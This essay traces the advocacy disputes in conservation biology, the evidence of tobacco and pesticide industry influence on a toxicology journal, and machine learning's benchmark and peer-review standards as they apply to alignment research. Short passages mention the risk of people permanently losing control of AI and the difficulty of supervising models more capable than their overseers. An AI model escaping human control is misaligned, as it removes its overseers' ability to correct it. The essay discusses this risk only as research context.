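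Soulé also used these values to mark who was outside the field. He wanted conservation to stay politically separate from animal welfare, because conservationists protect populations and natural processes, and evolution depends on hunger, disease and predation.

### The society, the journal and the older fields

Soulé recruited some of his colleagues by telephone. In the Society for Conservation Biology's *The Soul(é) of Conservation*, one of them recalls asking what conservation was and being told, "Well, whatever it is, you are doing it!" The founders set up the society in May 1985 and started the journal in May 1987. A month later, more than 200 people came to the society's first annual meeting, in Montana. The journal's first editor, David Ehrenfeld, had written *The Arrogance of Humanism*, which Soulé cited among writings on the value of other species.

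Soulé distinguished the new field from wildlife management, forestry and fisheries biology in two ways. Those fields mostly served economic and recreational aims, because their funders paid for that. They also concentrated on a few valuable species, such as deer, ducks and timber trees, while conservation biologists cared about whole communities of plants and animals. He conceded that the second difference was already fading.

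Wildlife biologists objected that they had been doing this work for decades. Two of them, Jensen and Krausman, asked in the title of a 1993 article whether the field's literature was "new wine or just a new bottle". The ornithologist Dale Gawlik traced its central ideas to Aldo Leopold, who wrote the first textbook on game management, and to later studies of prairie chickens and harriers. They had a point, and Soulé himself acknowledged that many wildlife biologists honoured Leopold's ethics. The founders mainly added an institution in which a researcher could build a career on species that nobody hunts or sells.

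Ecologists had long worried that campaigning would damage their standing as scientists. In the 1940s the Ecological Society of America withdrew its support from a committee that lobbied to preserve natural areas. The committee's founder, Victor Shelford, and his allies left to form a separate group, which became The Nature Conservancy, now one of the world's largest environmental organisations.

The new society had the same worry, and for years it kept its campaigning somewhat separate from its journal. According to a Society for Conservation Biology (2009) account, it started a newsletter mainly to save the journal's pages for peer-reviewed articles, though the president at the time also wanted a place to debate controversial issues. It secured money for a policy office only in 2006, after what the society called "20 years of anxious preparation and debate".

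The society also wanted papers whose findings applied beyond a single species or place, a rule that may have excluded more work than any dispute about advocacy. The rule helped distinguish *Conservation Biology* from wildlife journals full of single-species studies, but people trying to save one species in one place mostly produce that kind of study. *Changing of the guard* (2022), an editorial by the founding editor of *Conservation Science and Practice*, one of the society's later journals, argued that the standard had shut out "the bulk of conservation science". The newer journal dropped the requirement and invited local case studies, including reports of failed strategies.

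### The removal of Erica Fleishman

Erica Fleishman became editor-in-chief of *Conservation Biology* in January 2010. She had edited all 64 issues of the society's newsletter, so she knew the members' arguments about policy well.

The journal had published much of the debate about advocacy. In *Policy advocacy in science* (2007), Scott, Rachlow and colleagues looked for advocacy in randomly chosen papers from six journals, including *Conservation Biology*, and surveyed researchers about it. A 2009 review by Nelson and a co-author found the wider literature confused, with a surprising number of papers unclear about which side they supported and many arguing for both.

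In 2011, with Fleishman as editor, the journal published a proposal by Michael Scott and Janet Rachlow, which Curry (2012) reprinted at length in *Refocusing the debate about advocacy*. They had surveyed 129 past and present leaders of three professional societies and received 64 replies. Most respondents agreed that advocacy includes promoting a particular policy and sharing results only with like-minded groups. Scott and Rachlow advised authors to write conditional statements instead, which present what follows from the research without revealing what the author wants. For example, an author might write that if the goal is to keep an ecosystem working, policies X and Y will fail and policy Z will succeed with 95 percent probability.

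*The Science Police*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that the society fired Fleishman in 2012 after she had asked some authors to remove advocacy statements from their research papers. An earlier article in the same magazine, *The Battle for the Soul of Conservation Science*, reported that the firing brought charges of political interference, but it did not give the board's reasons or describe how the authors had responded. Given the order of events, her requests plausibly led to the firing, but boards also remove editors over workload, money or personal conflict.

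There is also no vote to show how the members divided. *Beyond advocacy* (Garrard 2016) cites the 2007 survey as evidence that conservation biologists supported advocacy in papers if it was open and based on evidence. If that was still the majority view in 2012, an editor who removed such advocacy was enforcing a stricter standard than most of her authors wanted. But members who accepted some advocacy could still disagree about whether a particular sentence had enough evidence, and an editor has to decide that for each manuscript.

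### The "new conservation" dispute

While the society was changing editors, a larger quarrel began over what conservation was for. Peter Kareiva, chief scientist of The Nature Conservancy, had testified in the 1990s for environmentalists trying to protect the spotted owl from logging. There he saw loggers with children on their laps, holding signs that accused the other side of caring more about owls than about people. He and the ecologist Michelle Marvier later proposed revised principles for the field.

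Kareiva and Marvier published *What is Conservation Science?* (2012) in *BioScience*, the journal that had carried Soulé's article. They argued that people now dominate the planet, so conservationists should try to benefit people and biodiversity together, draw on the social sciences, and work with corporations. Kareiva also thought his colleagues underestimated how well nature recovers from damage.

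Soulé replied in a 2013 editorial in *Conservation Biology*, calling the programme "a radical departure from conservation" and predicting that it would hasten ecological collapse and wipe out thousands of kinds of plants and animals. Researchers could try to test the prediction. The description of the programme as a departure is boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, since it places Kareiva and Marvier outside the field whether or not their methods would save species.

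Other critics attacked the evidence. Daniel Doak and colleagues argued in *What is the future of conservation?* that the new approach had little support from biology or social science, and rested on a belief that human wants should come first. That belief is a value judgment, but so were Soulé's four statements, as he had said. Kareiva and Marvier also exaggerated how new their concern for people was. Soulé had written in 1985 that anyone recommending a national park should consider indigenous peoples, the local economy and the lost profits from logging.

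The dispute soon became personal. Soulé, the Harvard biologist E. O. Wilson and others complained about Kareiva to the president of The Nature Conservancy, and the ecologist Stuart Pimm, writing in the journal *Biological Conservation*, likened him to a prostitute working for industry. Pimm was in effect alleging industry capture, and the Conservancy did have a partnership with Dow Chemical. But the critics did not show that a sponsor had influenced what any journal accepted.

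In November 2014 Heather Tallis and Jane Lubchenco published an appeal in *Nature* for a "unified and diverse conservation ethic" that would accept moral, aesthetic and economic reasons for protecting nature. It had 240 co-signatories, according to Brown University (2014). Tallis and Lubchenco wanted teachers to cover the field's varied history, and conservationists to make room for underrepresented scientists, companies and religious groups. Tallis was the Conservancy's lead scientist, so the appeal was not neutral, although Lubchenco had run the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency.

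Kareiva and Marvier were always able to publish, and a week after the appeal Kareiva and Soulé spoke at the same conference, so the field did not split into two that ignored each other. It still had not settled its aims, though, and in January 2026 the board of the society's North American section approved a new definition of conservation (SCB North America, 2026). According to Conservation Works' *A New Definition of Conservation*, a former Washington state wildlife commissioner had suggested redefining the term after he and other commissioners kept returning to the same ethical questions without resolving them.

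### Whether papers should argue for action

Robert Lackey, a fisheries scientist and co-author of the 2007 survey, makes a strong case for keeping advocacy out. He objects to what he calls normative science, information that researchers develop or present with an unstated policy preference. Scientists can estimate what removing a dam would do to salmon, but that estimate alone isn't enough to decide whether to remove it. If researchers build their preference into the analysis, readers who trust the science accept a political judgment without noticing. Peer reviewers can't easily correct this, because they can check a population model but have no special competence in weighing salmon against electricity.

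Preferences can also affect which findings get published. In 2013 the ecologist Mark Vellend submitted a paper to *Nature* showing that, on average, the number of plant species in local areas had not fallen, even as species disappeared worldwide. One reviewer wrote that the paper's large policy implications raised the bar for acceptance, and feared that journalists would report that biodiversity was not declining. *Nature* rejected the paper, and another leading journal soon published it. Kareiva and Marvier say that, as editors, they had seen reviewers worry as much about political fallout as about rigour. This was only one review, and other ecologists later criticised such studies on scientific grounds, arguing that the sites were unrepresentative. But when reviewers demand stronger evidence for unwelcome findings like this one, the published record makes nature look worse off than it is,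 and readers can't correct for this because they never see the rejected papers.

One argument for open advocacy is that the field's values already affect which species researchers study and which losses they count as damage. Deleting a paper's final recommendation keeps that influence but removes the one sentence that would have alerted the reader to it. Open advocacy is therefore less misleading than the hidden kind that worries Lackey. Delay also does harm in a crisis discipline. A government setting a park boundary this year needs to know what the people who studied the forest would do, and companies that want the timber will offer their own advice.

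Garrard adds that there is little evidence that advocacy damages a scientist's credibility, and that the main risk comes from poorly supported advocacy. Garrard's evidence includes a survey in which 87 percent of scientists thought they should take an active part in public debates about science policy. That figure doesn't measure public trust in scientists, and it doesn't cover advocacy in research papers. In a more direct test in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues showed Americans statements by a fictional climate scientist. They found that advocating action did little harm to the scientist's credibility, except when the scientist recommended building nuclear power stations.

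Scott and Rachlow's conditional statements answer most of Lackey's objection, and a reader who shares the stated goal can still see at once what to do. They don't remove the author's values entirely, because someone still has to choose which goals and policies to compare. They are also harder to write than the example suggests, because a researcher in Soulé's kind of emergency will rarely have a figure like 95 percent. An editor could reasonably require them in the results, allow a labelled recommendation at the end, and leave fuller argument to editorials like Soulé's.

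AI alignment researchers also want to prevent a harm, and the field's editors face a similar choice. The editors of the new Alignment Journal, for instance, say they will not judge papers by political agenda. But conservation biologists could count species and habitats already lost. Soulé could point to hundreds of vertebrate extinctions over the previous few centuries, few if any of them natural. So if an editor cut a paper's recommendation, the paper usually still had a measured decline to report. Alignment researchers can measure misbehaviour in existing systems, but many of them most want to prevent people from permanently losing control of AI, and that has never happened.

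Even in conservation, recorded extinctions supported only part of the argument. Soulé also warned in 1985 that millions of species could disappear within his readers' lifetimes. The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists roughly 900 species as extinct since 1500, a figure that omits the many species that vanished before anyone described them.

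## How industry influenced a journal on chemical and drug safety

Stuart Pimm accused Peter Kareiva of working for industry, but nobody showed that a company had influenced what a conservation journal published. Critics of *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, a journal on chemical and drug safety, have more evidence of industry influence, because lawsuits forced tobacco and pesticide companies to hand over internal files.

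Regulatory toxicologists study how poisonous substances are so that governments can decide whether and how people may use them. In a typical test, they give groups of animals different daily doses and find the highest one that does no visible harm. They then divide that dose by a safety factor, often 100, to allow for differences between animals and people, and from one person to another. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, a factor of 100 sets the limit for people at 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

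Laws in most rich countries require the maker of a drug or pesticide to test it and submit the results, and government agencies run few of these tests themselves. Officials also read published studies, which can reveal harms that the required tests miss. Review articles save them from reading hundreds of separate reports. Companies and their opponents cite the same studies and reviews in court. A paper in a specialist journal can therefore affect which products stay on sale, even if few scientists read it.

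### The letter of 2002

The journal dates from 1981 and is the official publication of the International Society of Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology. In November 2002 The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that the society's sponsors included Dow Agrosciences, the drug company Merck and the R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company. *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, an article on the campaigners' wiki Powerbase, also lists Monsanto and a chemical industry lobby group among past and present sponsors. In June 1999 the society's council met at the Washington office of the chemical industry's chief law firm, according to GMWatch's *Inside the academic journal that corporations love*.

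The Chronicle's report was about a letter that 45 scientists had just sent to the journal's publisher, Academic Press, which belonged to Elsevier. Virginia Sharpe of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, had coordinated it. The signatories wanted the publisher to break with the society and reorganise the editorial board. They complained that the journal did not list its editors' industry ties or require authors to disclose theirs. One of their examples was the editor, Gio Gori. The Tobacco Institute, the tobacco industry's lobbying arm, had paid him $30,000 to write an article dismissing the dangers of second-hand smoke, and the journal had published it in 1991.

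The signatories disagreed about how serious the journal's problems were. Lynn Goldman, a professor at Johns Hopkins, thought the journal might simply have been slow to adopt disclosure, which had only recently become normal. Ronald Melnick, a government toxicologist, said many of its articles were opinion pieces that might not hold up at a more scientific journal. Gori replied that it was "the height of arrogance" to suggest that Elsevier suppress a publication because somebody disagreed with it.

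In January 2003 the publisher introduced a disclosure policy, but it did not break with the society, and Gori remained editor until 2009. In October 2003 the *International Journal of Occupational and Environmental Health* published the letter, *Re: Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, by Axelson, Balbus and colleagues. That journal's founding editor, Joseph LaDou, had signed the letter, as had David Egilman, who later became its editor.

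### Fifty-two papers on tobacco and nicotine

Ten years after the disclosure policy began, the journal was still publishing a great deal of work by people with tobacco ties. Clayton Velicer, Gideon St. Helen and Stanton Glantz (2018) took every paper on tobacco or nicotine that it published between January 2013 and June 2015, 52 in all. They worked out who had funded the authors, and classed each paper's conclusions as positive, negative or neutral for the tobacco industry. UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Recent papers showing Tobacco Industry influence in peer-reviewed journals and the ADA* (2017) summarises the results:

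| Conclusion for the industry | Papers with industry ties | Papers without |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 0 |
| Neutral | 12 | 0 |
| Negative | 0 | 2 |

The team traced the editors' ties by searching the internet and an archive of internal tobacco company documents, most of which became public through lawsuits. They found that the editor, four of the seven associate editors and 14 of the 38 editorial board members had worked or consulted for tobacco companies.

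The team reported that the link between ties and conclusions was very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001). If the two negative conclusions had fallen on papers at random, the probability of both landing on the two papers without ties would be 1 in 1,326, which is also below 0.001. But the result depends heavily on those two papers. If the team had classed one of them as neutral, the equivalent probability would have been 1 in 26.

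The calculation also doesn't show why the two went together. The editors may have favoured papers that suited the industry, or tobacco scientists may have sent their papers to a journal where they felt welcome while independent researchers went elsewhere. Velicer and his co-authors had no record of rejected manuscripts and no comparison journal, so they could not tell these explanations apart. The *BMJ* and several of its sister journals stopped accepting tobacco-funded research in 2013, the year the sample begins, which left industry scientists with fewer places to publish.

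A conclusion that suits the industry can still be correct. A paper reporting that e-cigarette vapour contains fewer toxic chemicals than smoke would presumably count as positive, and most independent toxicologists would agree with it. Glantz, who co-wrote the study, was not impartial either, since he had campaigned against the tobacco industry for decades. Classing a conclusion as neutral or positive also takes some judgment. The counts of editors' ties depend less on judgment, but they include anyone who had ever done such work.

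In an earlier study, published in 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on second-hand smoke from more than one journal and found that 37 percent concluded it was harmless. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written about three-quarters of those. The quality of the reviews did not explain why these authors and others reached different conclusions.

### The ghostwritten glyphosate review

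In 2000 the journal published a review concluding that the weedkiller Roundup poses no health risk to humans. The named authors were Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of whom worked for Monsanto, which made Roundup. In 2017 a cancer lawsuit made public an email in which a Monsanto employee proposed saving money on a new paper by "us doing the writing and they would just edit & sign their names". The employee added that this was how the company had handled the 2000 review.

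The journal retracted the review only in November 2025. By then other papers had cited it 614 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). The researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes had found that scientists, officials and Wikipedia editors kept citing it uncritically after the email came out, and in July 2025 they asked for a retraction. The co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, said that nobody had complained to him directly before. Kaurov said the journal's editors finished their investigation within a month, and he called their conduct exemplary, so they don't seem to have been protecting the company.

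In the notice, Van den Berg also criticised the review for relying on Monsanto's unpublished studies to judge the cancer risk, although other studies existed. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replied that the review's acknowledgements had thanked Monsanto scientists for their contributions. Readers could learn from the acknowledgements that company staff had helped, but not that they might have written the text.

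### Influence without false papers

The ghostwriting was deceptive, but a company can influence a journal without deceiving anyone. In 2017 Andreas Lundh, Bero and colleagues pooled earlier comparisons of drug and device studies. Company-funded studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies, yet did about as well on standard checks for bias. The difference must come at least partly from choices those checks don't cover.

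A journal's board makes some of these choices, as its members advise on scope and often review papers. The Center for Public Integrity's *Science for Sale* reports that scientists and lawyers employed by industry filled much of this journal's board and that of *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*. Some members were consultants who also earned money as expert witnesses. Such people may judge every paper honestly and still share assumptions about which results are worrying.

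Editors may struggle to find independent reviewers. Celeste Monforton, a lecturer in environmental and occupational health, told ProPublica in *Sudden shift at a public health journal leaves scientists feeling censored* that most experts in occupational health work for industry in some way. There are few academic posts and little independent funding. A journal in a neighbouring subject could therefore end up with industry reviewers even if nobody planned it.

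Funders also decide which studies researchers do. Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2024) found in *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* that research with tobacco company money or involvement is mostly in chemistry, toxicology, pharmacology and agriculture, and much less often about health. A regulator could read dozens of accurate papers in a journal on the chemistry of smoke and learn little about who gets ill.

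Later reviews can then hide where the evidence came from. Industry funded much of the available research on newer nicotine products. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* examined reviews paid for by the foundation, which Philip Morris International had funded. Several relied on tobacco-funded studies without disclosing that funding. One review of e-cigarettes and lung health cited work funded by five tobacco companies or their subsidiaries, which readers could discover only by looking up each cited paper.

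Test standards may matter most, because they affect every later study. American regulators introduced rules called Good Laboratory Practice in the late 1970s, after investigators found that a large commercial laboratory had faked safety tests. The rules require detailed records and procedures, which companies can afford but university laboratories often can't. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration judged bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, to be safe, relying mainly on two industry-funded studies that met the rules. Three years earlier, Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes had found that 94 of 104 government-funded studies of low doses reported effects, while none of the 11 industry-funded studies did. The rules make fraud harder, but they don't prevent a study from using a strain of rat that is insensitive to the chemical being tested.

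The choice of units can have a similar effect. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered*, which Glantz co-wrote, reports that Philip Morris tested cigarettes containing 333 additives in the late 1990s, and that by 1997 it had joined two toxicology societies to help its scientists present and publish results. The company's published papers compared toxic chemicals per milligram of smoke particles. If an additive raised the particles from 10 to 12 milligrams per cigarette and a carcinogen from 100 to 120 nanograms, the smoker would inhale 20 percent more of the carcinogen, but the amount per milligram would stay at 10 nanograms. When Glantz and his colleagues recalculated the company's results per cigarette, they found that 15 carcinogens had risen by at least 20 percent.

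### The case for publishing industry science

The law requires companies to test their products, and they know more about those products than anyone else. If journals refused to publish companies' research, much of it would reach regulators anyway, but fewer outsiders could read and criticise it. Philip Morris's critics could recalculate its results because they could compare its publications with its internal data.

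A scientist's employer also doesn't determine whether a result is true. The Fox News opinion column *Fake Fat, Fake Fears* accused the organisers of the 2002 letter of attacking the journal instead of challenging its science. The FDA had cited two of the journal's studies on olestra, a fat substitute that Sharpe's group opposed. In one, researchers gave olestra crisps to people who had reported allergic reactions to them, and none reacted again. A sceptic could repeat that experiment without knowing who had paid for it. Some of the industry's critics have financial interests too. Egilman often testified as a paid expert for people suing companies.

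In July 2026 more than 60 scientists, most of them toxicologists, called on the journal to reverse the glyphosate retraction. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argued that the notice identified no scientific flaw. They said that the original authors had disclosed leaving out some studies they couldn't access, and that later expert panels with all the data had reached similar conclusions. The signatories included Gori and people from Dow and several consulting firms, though by the signatories' own argument this doesn't make them wrong.

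They have a good case on the chemistry. Many regulators consider glyphosate safe when people use it as directed, although the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic in 2015. But they treat authorship as a minor procedural issue, when a review's writers decide which studies to include and how much weight to give each. Readers rely on that judgment and need to know whose it is. The argument that disclosed ties are harmless doesn't apply to hidden authorship, because readers can't allow for a tie they don't know about.

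### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Disclosure is the most common safeguard, but many authors don't comply fully. *Smoke and mirrors* (2023) examined 553 publications from 2010 to 2021 by ten authors who had all received tobacco money, directly or indirectly. They made complete declarations in 33 percent of the publications, incomplete ones in 51 percent and none in 16 percent. An expert panel had picked the ten, so the figures may not apply to authors in general. *Environmental Health Perspectives* had one of the stricter policies, but a survey by Sharpe's group identified three articles there, or 8.6 percent, with conflicts that the group thought the authors should have disclosed, according to the journal's own *EHP strengthens conflict of interest policy*.

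Even full disclosure may not change what a journal accepts. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in which only some reviewers saw the authors' disclosures, and both groups rated the manuscripts almost identically. Disclosure does seem to affect readers. In a 2012 experiment by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, doctors trusted invented drug trials less when the trials were described as company-funded, however rigorous the design. This distrust is useful if company studies are biased in ways readers can't see, but it also leads readers to undervalue good ones.

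There is little direct evidence on recusal, in which an editor with a stake in a paper hands it to a colleague. Recusal causes almost no difficulty at a large general journal, but at *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* in the years Velicer studied, it would have left three associate editors to handle every tobacco paper.

Some journals and societies exclude the tobacco industry altogether. The Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco (SRNT) bars tobacco company employees from membership and its annual meeting, and company-funded research from its journal. BMJ Group has extended its ban to authors with personal financial ties to the industry. *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology* acknowledges that journals with such bans act partly for reasons of social justice that people would not regard as scientific. A ban keeps industry papers out of one journal, but researchers can submit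 them to another with weaker rules.

Mixed funding has a more encouraging record, though most of the evidence comes from one organisation. The US government and carmakers have funded the Health Effects Institute since 1980. In the 1990s industry groups disputed a Harvard study that linked fine particles in the air to early death, and Harvard would not make its participants' records public. The institute arranged for outside analysts to examine the raw data. In 2000 they confirmed the main finding, which some of the institute's funders did not welcome. The analysts' access to the data probably mattered as much as who paid them.

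Outside editors can help, but publishers can replace them. Taylor & Francis appointed Andrew Maier to succeed Egilman at the journal that had printed the 2003 letter. GroundUp's *Scientific journal threatened by vested interests* describes Maier, who had also published in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, as highly sympathetic to industry in interpreting data. Board members asked for assurance that the appointment was not a corporate takeover, and in November 2017 the board resigned in protest. The scientists who wrote to Elsevier in 2002 had wanted a publisher to overrule a journal's leadership, but many of them would have opposed how Taylor & Francis did it.

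### The comparison with AI

AI developers likewise hold the data outsiders need. They know what they trained a model on, how people use it and how their unreleased models behave. They also employ many of the people best qualified to review a safety paper. Technology companies have sponsored the main academic conference on AI fairness.

Outsiders can test a released AI model in an afternoon, whereas a cancer study in rats takes about two years. But pesticide makers have to give regulators their safety studies before they can sell a product, and few laws require AI developers to do the same. Researchers learned how tobacco companies had influenced science mainly because American courts released millions of internal documents, and the European Environment Agency points out that nobody has comparable access to most other industries' documents. When a developer submits a paper about a model that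 nobody else can use, reviewers can check whether the conclusions follow from the reported results, but they can't tell whether the developer left out tests that went badly.

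## How machine learning's reviewing standards treat alignment research

For most of its history, alignment research had no journals of its own, so researchers who wanted peer review usually sent their papers to the general conferences of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn a task from data. The main ones are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Most of their reviewers work on making systems perform better, and they expect the same kind of evidence from alignment papers as from each other's. A journal editor in the 1980s did much to shape that expectation.

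### Langley's call for experiments

In 1988, two years after founding the journal *Machine Learning*, Pat Langley asked authors for more experiments in an editorial, *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*. He thought most learning programs were too complicated to analyse mathematically, so researchers should change one thing at a time, such as a part of the program or the amount of error in the data, and measure the effect on performance.

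The obvious way to measure a program that sorts examples into categories was the percentage it got right on examples kept out of its training. Langley explained that this number means little by itself. If 90 percent of the examples belong to one category, a program that always guesses that category scores 90 percent, so a learning program that scores 91 percent is barely better. If 30 percent of the examples are mislabeled, a score of 69 percent is good.

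Langley wrote that experiments were worthwhile only to the extent that they "illuminate the nature of learning mechanisms". *Research Papers in Machine Learning*, another early editorial in the journal, let authors evaluate a program by comparing it with how people learn. But the 1988 editorial put performance first. Other measures, such as how easily people could understand what a program had learned, were "not relevant unless accompanied by an improvement in performance". Read strictly, this would exclude much of today's interpretability research, in which people try to explain what happens inside a model without making it better at its task.

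Shared data soon made scores easy to compare, because anyone could test a new program on the same datasets as everyone else. David Aha, then a graduate student, put online the collection now known as the UCI repository, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Jaime Carbonell, the journal's editor by 1992, complained that researchers used these datasets to report percentages "without regard to performance on a larger external task". In 2006 Drummond wrote in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* that a paper typically needed many tables of results and a closing statistical test to get into a major conference or journal. He thought the field had ignored most of Langley's advice.

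Langley came to a similar view in *The changing science of machine learning* (2011), which argued that the repository had drawn too much effort into classification (sorting examples into categories) and regression (predicting a number), and that other problems, such as how a program might learn to plan, had suffered. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012), by the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, repeats his point and reports that, of 148 papers at ICML in 2011, 37 percent used data from the repository and 23 percent used only repository data or data their authors had generated.

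In 2012 Langley founded a second journal, *Advances in Cognitive Systems*, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Pat Langley*. It was for research on broad, human-like intelligence, which he thought machine learning had abandoned. Langley had done more than any other editor to promote experiments, yet his new journal was for papers that didn't fit the standard. But he may have overestimated the datasets' influence, since companies also wanted good classifiers and paid for them.

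### The resignations of 2001

In October 2001, forty members of *Machine Learning*'s editorial board resigned in protest because the publisher, Kluwer, charged for access to papers that researchers had written and reviewed without pay. They already had an alternative in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which Leslie Kaelbling of MIT had founded the year before. Anyone could read it online for free, and authors kept their copyright.

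Kluwer kept the old journal's name, back issues and subscribers, and *Machine Learning* still exists under a different publisher. But within a few years many researchers regarded the free journal as the better place to publish. A journal's prestige depends on respected people agreeing to edit it, review for it and send it their best work. If enough of them leave together, they can take most of the prestige with them, whereas one junior editor resigning alone would have achieved nothing.

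The change of owner had little effect on what counted as a good paper, because the same people were judging the papers. A new owner wouldn't help alignment researchers who dislike the standards at NeurIPS or ICML either. Non-profits run by researchers already own those conferences, so alignment researchers would have to persuade their colleagues to change the standards.

### How benchmark scores became the test of merit

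A benchmark consists of a task, a shared dataset and a rule for scoring. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces its rise to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. For decades DARPA had given leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions, and the researchers had never agreed on what intelligence was or how to judge their progress. In 1985, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition proposed a competition. Each team's program would transcribe recordings it had never encountered, and the team with the most accurate program would win the money.

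In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model narrowly beat a system built from hand-written rules, and the next year it won easily. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not changed their minds. Other branches of AI adopted contests too, and conferences began to host their own. Koch and Peterson write that a record score eventually became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the major conferences.

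Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including the officials who introduced the contests and some of the field's first editors. They also searched 90,000 papers from 14 conferences between 1993 and 2018 for five families of methods. From 2013 the number of papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, rose very fast. The numbers for the other families stayed flat, so their share of the growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", a field organised around one method and one measure of success.

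The counts are good evidence that deep learning took over, but weaker evidence that reviewing standards were responsible. In 2012 a neural network won a well-known image recognition contest by more than ten percentage points, and researchers would probably have noticed that under any reviewing standard. Koch and Peterson attribute much of deep learning's rise to graphics chips, large datasets and money from Google and Facebook. Their claim about what reviewers required is also too strong, because NeurIPS and ICML have always accepted some papers whose main result is a theorem.

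Benchmarks also helped researchers whom reviewers distrusted. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma, and that minds began to change only after striking results on a familiar benchmark. But in 2012 Yann LeCun, one of deep learning's pioneers, withdrew a paper from a computer vision conference, complaining that the reviewers had dismissed it despite its record results. The next year he founded ICLR with Yoshua Bengio and others. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes ICLR as a venue dedicated to deep learning. It now ranks with the two older conferences.

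A conference's standards can change within a decade. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won a NeurIPS prize for a 2007 paper. In their speech they recalled that the "rigor police" of the earlier period had made them prove their claims, and compared current deep learning to alchemy. LeCun replied that avoiding effective methods because no theory explains them is like looking for lost keys under a street light. His criticism could also apply to choosing problems because they come with a score.

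An alignment paper with a measurable result fits this system well. If an unknown author finds a way to make a model refuse dangerous requests more reliably, reviewers can see the improvement in a table. Safety papers multiplied between 2020 and 2025, and many relied on automated metrics.

Benchmarks are difficult to build for systems more capable than the people supervising them, because a benchmark needs correct answers and the supervisors don't have them. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as having a weak model supervise a stronger one on questions whose answers people know and measuring how much the stronger model learns. The score is informative, but researchers can't tell from it whether the method would still work when nobody can check the answers, which is the important question.

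Some machine learning researchers have the same worry about their own subject. *Position* (2026) argues that reviewers should value a paper for its idea rather than for a marginal gain on a leaderboard, and cites evidence that random variation between training runs can swamp such gains. But *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, observes that benchmarks worked even though they broke the rules of statistics by having everyone test repeatedly on the same public data.

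### What an author can infer from one rejection

Reviewers apply their standards unevenly. NeurIPS has measured this twice, each time by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment as programme chairs and analyse it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

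| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |

In 2021 two sets of NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. One set accepted 206 and the other 195, and in 203 of these 401 acceptances (50.6 percent) the other committee rejected the paper. This is the source of the common remark that half the papers accepted at NeurIPS would change if the organisers ran the review again. Reviewers still did better than chance, since the committees disagreed on 23 percent of all papers and would have disagreed on 35 percent if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate.

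By the same figures, one rejection lowers an average paper's estimated chance of acceptance by the next committee from 22.7 percent to 14.9, while one acceptance raises it to 49. The 882 papers received 1,764 decisions, of which 1,363 were rejections, and in 203 of those cases the other committee accepted the paper. These figures include 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, a rejection lowers the chance from 26 percent to 18. A paper that half of all committees would accept still has a one in eight chance of three rejections in a row.

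One rejection is therefore weak evidence about an alignment paper's quality. Repeated rejection is harder to interpret, because both committees came from the same pool of reviewers, who, like journal editors with the same training, can agree in rejecting unfamiliar work. Five rejections could mean that the paper is weak or that reviewers across the pool object to its type. An author may be able to tell which from the written reviews, but not from the decisions alone. Neither team reported results for safety papers separately.

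Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees can agree and still be wrong. Two committees that accepted papers for having long reference lists, for example, would agree almost perfectly. They suggest that, since some mistakes are inevitable, it may be better for committees to make different ones, so that no type of paper is rejected everywhere. This is a benefit of noisy reviewing for an unconventional field. They also estimated that reviewers' individual opinions accounted for about half the variation in scores, and found no correlation between accepted papers' scores and their citations seven years later.

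To help unusual work, the 2014 conference let reviewers mark a paper as different enough to have a major impact, separately from its quality score. The instructions gave the example of a paper with too little evaluation that might open a new direction. But the two committees' marks correlated at only 0.27, so they seldom agreed on which papers these were. Reviewers in 2021 also disagreed about which papers needed ethical review. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, with only three in common.

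Accepting fewer papers makes the outcome more arbitrary. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated that if the 2021 NeurIPS committees had accepted 16 percent of papers instead of 23 percent, about 63 percent of the accepted papers would have changed on a second review. For the top 3 percent, which the conference highlights with talks, the figure was 89 percent.

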